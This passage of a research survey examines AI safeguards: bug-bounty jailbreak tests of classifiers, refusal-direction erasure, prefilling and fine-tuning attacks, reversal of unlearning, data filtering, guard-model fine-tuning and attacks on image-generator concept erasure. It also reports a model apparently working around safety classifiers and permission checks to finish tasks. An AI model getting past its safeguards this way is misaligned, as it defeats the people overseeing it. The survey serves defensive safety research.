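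### Four systems under attack

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four systems in turn. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the system to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions, with answers that scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's. Computing use is given relative to the oldest system.

| System | Protected model | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 100,000 queries | Computing cost |
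|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 |
| Cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 27.8 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Anthropic estimates that the production system would have a computing overhead of roughly 1% if it guarded Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

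The fall in vulnerabilities is much less certain because the counts are very small. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities, compared with one in the production system.

To test whether that could be luck, suppose the two systems were equally easy to break. They had 14 vulnerabilities between them, and the production system received 22.2% of their combined queries, so each vulnerability had a 22.2% chance of being in that system. The chance that it would have one or none is

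0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15

A result this good would therefore happen about 15% of the time with no real improvement. The same calculation for the other systems gives this:

| System | Vulnerabilities expected at the oldest system's rate | Found | Chance of so few without any improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier | 4.2 | 2 | 25% |
| Cascade | 10.6 | 5 | 11% |
| Production system | 3.7 | 1 | 15% |

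None of these differences is convincing alone. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and the chance of 8 or fewer is about 4.5%. This is reasonable evidence that classifiers which see both sides of a conversation are harder to beat, but it isn't strong, especially since nobody planned the comparison in advance.

There is no good evidence that the production system is safer than the other two newer systems. The 95% confidence interval for its true vulnerability rate is about 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000 queries, which includes the oldest system's rate of 1.9. Even if nobody had found a vulnerability in it, there would have been about a 4% chance of that happening by luck.

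These calculations also treat queries as independent, which they aren't. One skilled person can send thousands of queries and find several related attacks, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Cunningham and colleagues also report that the only serious vulnerability found in the production system took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest discovery in any other system. But the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually take less time than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally secure.

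The researchers also changed the test for the cascade and the production system. They replaced four of the eight questions, which could have moved the results in either direction because the questions in the first bounty varied so much in difficulty. They raised the top reward to $35,000, paid relatively less for attacks that answered fewer questions, and gave participants the old questions and grading rubrics for practice.

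In those later programmes, queries also no longer used up participants' credits. If participants therefore sent more speculative queries, the number of vulnerabilities found per query would fall even without better classifiers.

The protected models differed as well. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because earlier work found that a system's robustness depends mostly on its classifiers. Their argument is plausible for the weapons questions tested here, but the experiment can't confirm it, because they never ran two of these systems on the same questions with the same model.

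### What counts as universal

Participants found four attacks that got the oldest system to answer all eight questions at half detail. By their own account, these took an average of 27 hours' work. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours' work, and none on the cascade or the production system. Anthropic applies this standard when it says that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production system.

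A jailbreak is usually called universal if it works on most questions in a domain. The one serious vulnerability in the production system let attackers get answers to at least six of eight questions, so it meets that definition. The stricter standard is defensible, since someone attempting a complicated process may need help with every step. But the phrase "no universal jailbreak" makes it sound as though attackers got much less than they did.

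The cascade was also vulnerable to experts outside the bounty, who found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, but it is arguably the paper's most important result for anyone worried about well-resourced attackers, because the bounty participants had made 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak.

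The paper thanks the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and FAR.AI, a research organisation, for attacking versions of the system. It doesn't say who found the universal jailbreaks or whether outside experts had the same chance to attack the production system. The production system's better record is therefore evidence only of how well it resists bounty hunters.

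The problem extends beyond Anthropic's classifiers. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found that attacking each layer of an open-source pipeline in turn succeeded 71% of the time, while ordinary attacks had a 0% success rate.

### Safeguards on frontier models in 2026

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, soon became a public test of similar safeguards. In June, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful information from it on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied, according to SecurityWeek, that the posts didn't demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. Screenshots can't settle the dispute, because someone would have to judge how much the answers add to what a search engine provides.

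A different jailbreak prompted US export controls on the models. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on July 1 that a new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. This is a good repair, but the developer could train the classifier against this known attack, so the result is weak evidence that it would block a new one.

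Anthropic then proposed a scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks. An assessor scores how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they could turn it into a real attack and how easily they could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, where 4 is critical. Assessors can raise the level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but they can't lower it.

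The new scale is very different from the measure used in the bounties, which compared an answer with what an unguarded model would say. It puts a jailbreak at level 0 if it gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, even if it defeats every classifier. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that year would have been serious, but the same output would not help an attacker now because every scanner detects the flaw.

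The new scale comes closer to measuring harm, which is what matters. It also leaves more room for judgement than counting rubric points does, and Anthropic so far describes it as an early draft.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This does not rule out less severe jailbreaks, and the card elsewhere describes jailbreaking the safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

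Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards follow the production design. A probe screens all traffic and escalates anything it flags as cybersecurity-related to a separate language model, and the two then make the decision together. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long agentic tasks because it considers them the main route to widespread abuse. The bounties had tested only answers to set questions, so their results may not apply to such tasks.

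When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5.1, most interfaces send it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The classifiers triggered consistently throughout Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. With the safeguards off, the underlying model wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts against the JavaScript engine of an outdated Firefox version, which ran without some of the browser's usual protections. An attacker who gets past the classifiers has a lot to gain.

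Refusal training had not improved at the same pace. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Internal monitoring also caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, apparently to finish a user's task. Classifier designers have mostly planned for hostile users, not for a capable model that tries to get around a block.

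Biology safeguards have also moved from broad blocking to narrower rules. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the August update greatly reduced those blocks but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

The reliance on classifiers is especially clear in Anthropic's newest pair of models, released on November 9. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use it.

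Concept removal couldn't provide this arrangement with a single set of weights, because removing the dangerous knowledge for ordinary users would also remove it for vetted researchers. Classifiers outside the model can apply different rules to different customers. However, Fable's weights still contain all of Mythos's abilities, so a jailbreak of Fable can expose those that Anthropic meant to reserve for vetted users.

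How strong a model's safeguards need to be depends on what it could do without them. Anthropic judged that the 5.2 models don't reach its second biology threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but wasn't convinced that the company's tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Without that warning, Anthropic might learn too late that it needed stricter classifiers.

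Anthropic has also begun to base some of its production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, whereas a probe reduces that activity to a score, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

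## Fine-tuning experiments on language models

Someone who can fine-tune a model can change its weights, whereas the attackers in the bounty programmes could change only their requests. Very little fine-tuning is enough to undo refusal training. Removing dangerous knowledge should be harder to undo, because a model that stops refusing still can't provide information it doesn't contain, but whether it is harder depends heavily on how the developer removes the knowledge.

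### Why trained refusals are easy to undo

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) traced much of the weakness to the opening words of an answer. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the instructions. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2%.

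In ordinary writing, more refusal usually follows such an opening, so training can make a model look safe just by making the opening more likely. To find out whether that is what happens, Qi and colleagues compared the trained and base models at each position in a harmful answer. They used the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)], summed over every possible next token v

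Here p is the trained model's probability for a token and q is the base model's. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the trained model gives the first a probability of 95% and the base model gives it 5%, D is about 2.65. If the probabilities are 60% and 55%, D is about 0.005.

The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, because people who write model answers don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this, because a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuations that would be penalized.

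Trained refusals offer little protection once a model has begun a harmful answer. When researchers in one study supplied the first few tokens of such an answer, the attack success rate rose from near zero to more than 50%. They got better results by training the model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals.

This can't be the only weakness of refusal training, though. The models in the Purple Problem learned to avoid a word wherever it might appear, without relying on a refusal at the start, and optimised suffixes still made them produce it.

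Refusal also depends on something surprisingly simple inside the model, a single direction in its activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which covers 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across thousands of numbers.

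Erasing this pattern made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the pattern added, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. With the pattern erased and no system prompt, three Qwen models complied with 75–79% of 159 harmful requests, and three Llama 2 models complied with 61–80%.

With its default system prompt, Llama 2 complied with only 4–23% of requests. Anyone running an open-weight model can leave that prompt out, so the higher figures without it are the relevant ones for misuse. The gap still suggests that one direction didn't account for all of Llama 2's refusals.

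*Minionese* (2026) summarises two 2025 studies that revise the earlier claim that a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control it. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests more often and refusing harmless ones more often. Erasing directions left other refusal components in place, so the attack may remove refusal less completely than the 2024 result implied.

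The finding about opening tokens has held up better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that standard DPO only weakly suppresses harmful text later in an answer. Training in stages of increasing difficulty raised the average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models.

The model's internal signal of harm does not fade in the same way. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers. The activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless answers more clearly the further into the answer they were inserted.

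*DataShield* (2026) found something similar after fine-tuning on harmless data. The model's activations still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the model was more likely to comply. Such fine-tuning therefore seems to weaken the link between detecting harm and refusing, but leave detection mostly intact.

### How little fine-tuning it takes

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. The attack success rate was 1.5% before fine-tuning, 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The first few tokens of the answer changed the most.

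Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *TamperBench*, trying nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, mostly with up to 8 billion parameters. For each combination of model and tampering method, they ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. That limit excludes models that comply but have become useless. Without it, one attack cut a model's accuracy from 59% to 18%.

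A grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it was. The most effective attack on each model produced an average score above 0.74, and above 0.85 for every undefended model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models were no safer. Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples.

Harmless fine-tuning did less damage. Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 0.35 afterward, compared with 0.85 across the malicious attacks. The 0.35 figure probably overstates the damage for a typical customer, because the researchers again kept the most harmful of 40 trials. That choice makes sense for an attacker, who can try many settings, but a business training a customer-service bot isn't looking for the most harmful one.

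How much harmless fine-tuning data weakens safeguards also depends on the kind of data. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), earlier researchers weakened Llama 2's safeguards by training it on grade-school maths problems, and examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most harm. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that safeguards last longer when the original safety data is less similar to the fine-tuning data.

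Defences against fine-tuning have mostly failed. Hossain and colleagues tested five published models with built-in defences and themselves applied seven defences to other models. The published model trained with TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Another defence, Booster, cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 under a weakened attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Under the full attack, every version of Booster they tried scored at least 0.82.

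An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) showed that erasing the refusal direction, or supplying the start of the answer, defeats models built to resist fine-tuning. Adding refusal-direction erasure to the safety training made both that attack and fine-tuning less successful. A defence tested only against fine-tuning may leave the model open to an easier attack.

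### Unlearning that disrupts activations

Hossain and colleagues tested refusals, not the removal of knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test for removal, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). Its multiple-choice questions test knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that is related to weapons but not secret. Random guessing gives a score of 25%.

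Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, which they first called CUT. Researchers now mostly call it RMU, and *Exploration Hacking* (2026) treats the two as the same method. It fine-tunes the model to minimise this loss:

‖M(x) − (M₀(x) + c·h)‖² + α ‖M(z) − M₀(z)‖²

M gives the activations at one layer of the model being trained, and M₀ gives those at the same layer of a frozen copy of the original. The text x comes from a collection of hazardous material, such as papers on dangerous viruses, and z comes from Wikipedia. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text in the direction h, by a distance set by c. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

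Suppose the frozen copy's activations on a hazardous passage are (2, 1), h is (0, 1) and c is 10. Training then pushes the activations towards (2, 11), which is far from anything the later layers normally receive, so the model can't use the passage. In the CUT version, h is the difference between the activations for "You are a novice" and "You are an expert" in a hazardous subject. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual RMU version, in which h is a random direction.

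Li and colleagues reported these results:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr 7B after unlearning | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi 34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi 34B after unlearning | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

The unlearned model lost little general knowledge on average, but it did much worse on MMLU's virology and computer-security questions. It would therefore be less useful to a nurse or a network administrator.

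The method also seemed to resist jailbreaks. A suffix search got the original Yi model to answer within 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. However, that test used just one prompt from each of the two subjects.

Fine-tuning was much more effective. Training can satisfy the loss by shifting the activations without removing the facts from the weights, so an attacker may only need to shift the activations back.

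Fine-tuning an unlearned model on hazardous text could teach it the hazardous knowledge again, so recovering that knowledge doesn't show that it was there all along. Two studies from 2024 address this problem. One of them, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), fine-tuned unlearned models on 5 to 1,000 examples, including Wikipedia text with almost no hazardous content. A later survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), reports that as few as 10 unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous ability in models unlearned with RMU.

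Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave the attacker some of the supposedly removed facts and tested the model on others that can't be inferred from them. Fine-tuning on the attacker's facts recovered 88% of the model's original accuracy on the test facts. The model can't have learned the test facts from the attacker's data, so most of them must have stayed in the weights.

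*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tested a range of unlearning methods and found that all of them could be defeated, with fine-tuning among the most effective attacks.

Research from 2026 shows some improvement. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested NPO, which trains a model to make hazardous answers less likely. Fine-tuning the NPO-trained model on 60 hazardous samples raised its accuracy on WMDP biology from 26% to 63%. With the study's new defence, accuracy after the same attack was 36%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports less relearning, in a fairer comparison between models that had forgotten equally well at the start.

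Even with these gains, an attacker has to do little extra work. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) removed a deceptive behaviour instead of a body of knowledge. One version of the model showed the behaviour 2–3% of the time after the attacker trained it on ten examples, and 88% of the time after 25.

An unlearned model can also appear resistant because it is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy. Some other versions regained little, but only because unlearning had already severely damaged their general behaviour.

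### Training a new model on the unlearned model's outputs

Lee and colleagues asked whether an unlearned model could be robust if its outputs were perfect. They trained a small model on English and Korean and treated Korean as the forbidden knowledge. They trained a second model, the oracle, only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until the two gave almost identical outputs.

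Both models now behaved as if they had never seen Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A new model trained from random weights to imitate the oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Testing a model's answers therefore can't establish whether the knowledge is gone, since these models gave the same answers and differed only in their weights.

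This suggests a way to make ordinary unlearning last. The developer applies unlearning to a model, then trains a fresh model on its outputs, a technique called distillation. The fresh model copies the unlearned model's behavior but not its weights, which still contain the hidden knowledge.

In an arithmetic test, the forbidden skills were multiplication and division. An unlearning method that makes the model maximally uncertain on forbidden questions cut its accuracy on them from 87% to 1%. Accuracy on addition and subtraction also fell, from 88% to 80%. After distillation, the forbidden skills returned much more slowly over 500 steps of fine-tuning.

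Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

new starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

The model is unchanged when α = 0 and starts again from random weights when α and β both equal 1. Intermediate values of α take less computation and give less protection. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

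Those results come from small models with artificial tasks. On WMDP, with the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, the method slowed the return of removed knowledge but cut MMLU accuracy from 55% to 49%, even with α at 0.25. Raising α to 0.6 lowered MMLU accuracy to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Some rival methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability.

Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount Google used to train the original model. They're probably right that a large developer could do better, but none of these experiments show it at that scale. Developers already distil large models into cheaper ones, so unlearning first would add little to their costs.

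### Filtering the training data

A developer can also keep the knowledge out from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their pipeline worked in steps:

1. A language model read about 15,000 relevant scientific papers and listed technical terms, which the researchers narrowed to 6,178.
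2. A simple program searched every training document for these terms and passed any document with fewer than two of them.
3. A classifier read the remaining documents and discarded those it scored above a threshold.

The strong filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more terms. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens and used the classifier for the last 50 billion. Even the most compute-intensive version of the pipeline added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

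| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The multiple-choice row leaves out 405 WMDP questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so some of WMDP measures test-taking skill instead of knowledge of biology. In the second row, the model can't compare the options because it never sees them together. The filtered models score about as well there as they would by guessing.

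The strong filter discarded 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. Setting the classifier to discard only documents it rated more likely than not to be hazardous reduced this to 0.9%. Most of the text the strong filter discarded was therefore probably harmless, and standard benchmarks may not measure everything the models lost as a result.

The filtered models' resistance to fine-tuning is much more impressive than their drop in scores. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, over about 10,000 steps, and the models resisted throughout. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after ordinary training that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

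Ten thousand steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can do that can probably run it for longer. The researchers think getting the data is harder. They used a ready-made collection from the WMDP project, and that collection and the project's questions together cost more than $200,000 to create. A collection of truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble, though a state laboratory might already have one.

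The models were also weak. The unfiltered one answered only 43% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so there was little knowledge to remove. A more capable model might infer some of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding false biology to the training data, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. This kept more useful knowledge for the same reduction in the unwanted capability, and it worked better on larger models. The trend might reverse in models far larger than the study's largest, which had 7 billion parameters, because they could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

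In November 2026, *DETER* (2026) trained against the unwanted material as well as filtering it out, using medical knowledge as a stand-in. Suppressing whole medical documents made the knowledge harder to relearn than suppressing only the medical tokens, but it damaged the model's knowledge of biology more.

A model may well retain weapons knowledge even when its developer truthfully reports filtering its data, because the filters may have targeted something else. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with both data filtering and safety training, but the filters targeted sexual content and personal information. The developer says that future filters will target specific harms.

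### When the missing knowledge is in the prompt

A model without dangerous knowledge can still use it if somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer, and a search tool could supply the same text.

Concept removal doesn't train a model to refuse to discuss a subject, and a model that can summarise a harmless paper can also summarise a dangerous one. Filtered models that had also gone through circuit breaking resisted answering from the abstract, but none of the models resisted when the researchers fine-tuned them first and then supplied the abstract.

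How much this matters depends on what the model adds, since someone who already has the paper can read it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. The test therefore shows that filtered models can look up an answer, but not that they can plan a complicated project from material they have never seen, which would be more worrying.

A hosted model's ability to use information in its prompt could even be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could run one filtered model for everyone and give only trusted users access to a database of dual-use knowledge. This setup would partly solve the problem of serving vetted researchers with a single set of weights. It would probably work better for facts than for skills such as finding software flaws.

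Filtering training data also works less well on behaviour than on factual knowledge. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to jailbreak than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise facts from a small number of documents but can pick up a tendency to insult people or comply with bad requests from almost any text. A developer worried about harassment therefore still needs refusal training or a classifier.

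### Open weights and hosted fine-tuning

With open weights, a user can delete any external classifier, so protection depends on how hard the safeguards in the weights are to undo. Fine-tuning on around 100 harmful examples defeats refusal training, and fine-tuning on a few dozen or fewer sometimes defeats unlearning. Filtering the training data is the only method here that forces an attacker to find a large amount of specialised text, so it is the best choice for keeping weapons knowledge out of a model that anyone can download.

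The provider of a hosted fine-tuning service can reject harmful training examples, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but fine-tuning on harmless examples also weakens refusals. Hossain and colleagues cite attacks that disguise harmful training data so that moderation doesn't catch it. A model pretrained on filtered data would be harder to attack this way, because a customer would have to get hundreds of millions of tokens of hazardous text past the provider.

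The provider can also limit what training changes. Qi and colleagues designed a training loss that discourages large changes to the first few tokens, which made safeguards last longer. This helps only when the provider controls the training, since someone with the weights can use the ordinary loss instead.

The provider's input and output classifiers still run after a customer fine-tunes a model, but none of these studies measured how well they protect the fine-tuned model. The closest evidence comes from Ball and colleagues, who tested small guard models alongside generating models that had lost their refusals through fine-tuning. For each guard model, at least a fifth of jailbreaks passed both the input and output checks. A current commercial system should do better, but it would have no trained refusals to back it up.

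Fine-tuning could also make harmful answers harder for an output classifier to detect. A customer might be able to train a model to write fluently in a secret code, so that its answers lose less quality than disguised answers usually do. This is an inference, but it is a good reason to check the training data for codes as well as harmful content.

An activation probe has a different problem, because fine-tuning changes the activations it reads. The *DataShield* result suggests that a probe could still work after harmless fine-tuning, perhaps with some retraining. But a malicious customer might train the model to hide the signal the probe detects, so a provider shouldn't assume that a probe built for the original model will protect every customised version.

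A customer who can fine-tune a classifier can weaken it too. Guard models are language models with the same weakness, and businesses that run open ones may want to adapt them to their own subject. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) studied WildGuard, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard after fine-tuning on 2,000 random examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and reports that the models' internal separation between harmful and harmless prompts can collapse. A business could therefore disable its own safeguard without meaning to or noticing. It should test an adapted guard model on harmful prompts again before relying on it.

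## Experiments on erasing concepts from image generators

As with open text models, anyone who downloads an open image generator can run it without its classifiers. Stable Diffusion, the open model in most of these experiments, comes with a checker that screens finished pictures. *Concept Corrector* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) says that such checkers work well. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) says that they are easy to get round, and gives this as a reason to change the generator itself so that it can't draw, say, nudity or a particular celebrity.

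### From noise to picture

In training, a diffusion model receives captioned pictures with random noise mixed in and learns to predict the noise. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes some of the noise it predicts at each step, often over 50 steps. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and cross-attention layers let each part of the picture draw on the words that matter to it. At every step the model makes two predictions, one with the prompt c and one with an empty prompt ∅, and exaggerates the difference:

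guided prediction = ε(z, ∅) + γ [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)]

Here z is the noisy picture, ε is the predicted noise, and γ is usually 7.5 in these experiments.

ESD, an early erasure method, fine-tunes the model so that the prompt pushes the picture the opposite way. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, give the loss, in which ε₀ is the original model's prediction and c is now the concept to erase:

‖ε(z, c) − {ε₀(z, ∅) − η [ε₀(z, c) − ε₀(z, ∅)]}‖²

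Suppose the noise were a single number, and the original model predicted 0.2 with an empty prompt and 0.5 with "nudity". If η is 1, training moves the "nudity" prediction to −0.1. The guided prediction changes from 2.45 to −2.05, so asking for nudity steers the picture away from it.

UCE changes only the cross-attention layers. These layers multiply each word's vector by two matrices, which determine where in the picture the word applies and what it contributes there. UCE calculates new matrices from a formula, without training, so that a celebrity's name has the same effect as "a person". MACE combines a similar edit with fine-tuning.

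Later methods train against attacks. AdvUnlearn and STEREO repeatedly search for inputs that bring the concept back and erase those too. S-GRACE, from Yin and colleagues, speeds up the search by using what the text encoder has learned about related words, and takes four minutes per concept.

Li and colleagues found that erasing "nudity" with ESD changed the model's predictions for "naked" but had much less effect on "sexual" or "erotic". Their method, AEGIS, therefore learns a vector near the centre of the whole group of words and uses it to guide the erasure. With this change alone, the success rate of one attack on ESD fell from 76% to 26%.

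### The standard count

The usual test runs 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures and counts the exposed body parts that a detector called NudeNet finds. Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*, give these results, mostly collected from earlier papers:

| Model | Nudity detections | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
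|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 751 | 14.04 | 31.34 |
| ESD | 55 | 15.10 | 30.21 |
| UCE | 165 | 14.07 | 30.85 |
| MACE | 123 | 13.42 | 29.41 |

FID measures how far a set of generated pictures differs statistically from real photographs, and the CLIP score measures how well pictures match their prompts. Both were computed on pictures generated from ordinary captions unrelated to nudity. ESD removed 93% of the nudity detections and slightly worsened both scores.

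The count is a reasonable guide to how often an ordinary user would see nudity by accident. We can infer little from it about attackers, because nobody wrote these prompts to beat an erased model or tried again after a failure.

### Optimised prompts

UnlearnDiffAtk, one of the strongest prompt attacks, searches for extra words that make the erased model predict the same noise as the original model for the forbidden concept. The search requires access to the model's weights. The table shows how often this attack and two other kinds recovered nudity. The first column of results, for optimised prompts, comes from *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), except the original model's figure, which is from Yin and colleagues. The other columns come from *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which replaces NudeNet with a stricter grader, a vision-language model used to detect recognisable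 explicit nudity.

| Model | Optimised prompts, NudeNet | Optimised prompts, stricter grader | Ordinary prompts | Learned embeddings | Text-free inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 40% | 36% | – | 42% |
| ESD | 76% | 6% | 3% | 47% | 39% |
| UCE | 79% | 8% | 0% | 15% | 42% |
| MACE | 82% | 8% | 0% | 18% | 43% |
| AdvUnlearn | 23% | 1% | 0% | 49% | 45% |
| STEREO | 25% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 48% |
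| VisualErase | – | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The measured success of attacks depends more on the grader than on the erasure method. When the nudity detector NudeNet grades the images, optimised prompts get past ESD, UCE and MACE about four times in five, which would make those methods nearly useless against an attacker. Under a stricter grader, the prompts rarely succeed. *VisualErase* found that NudeNet often flags censored or non-explicit pictures, so many of the published attack successes may be false positives, though the stricter grader could also be missing some real nudity.

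Prompt attacks do work on other concepts. A classifier recognised Van Gogh's style in 96% of attacks on the original model, 32% on ESD, 2% on AdvUnlearn and none on STEREO.

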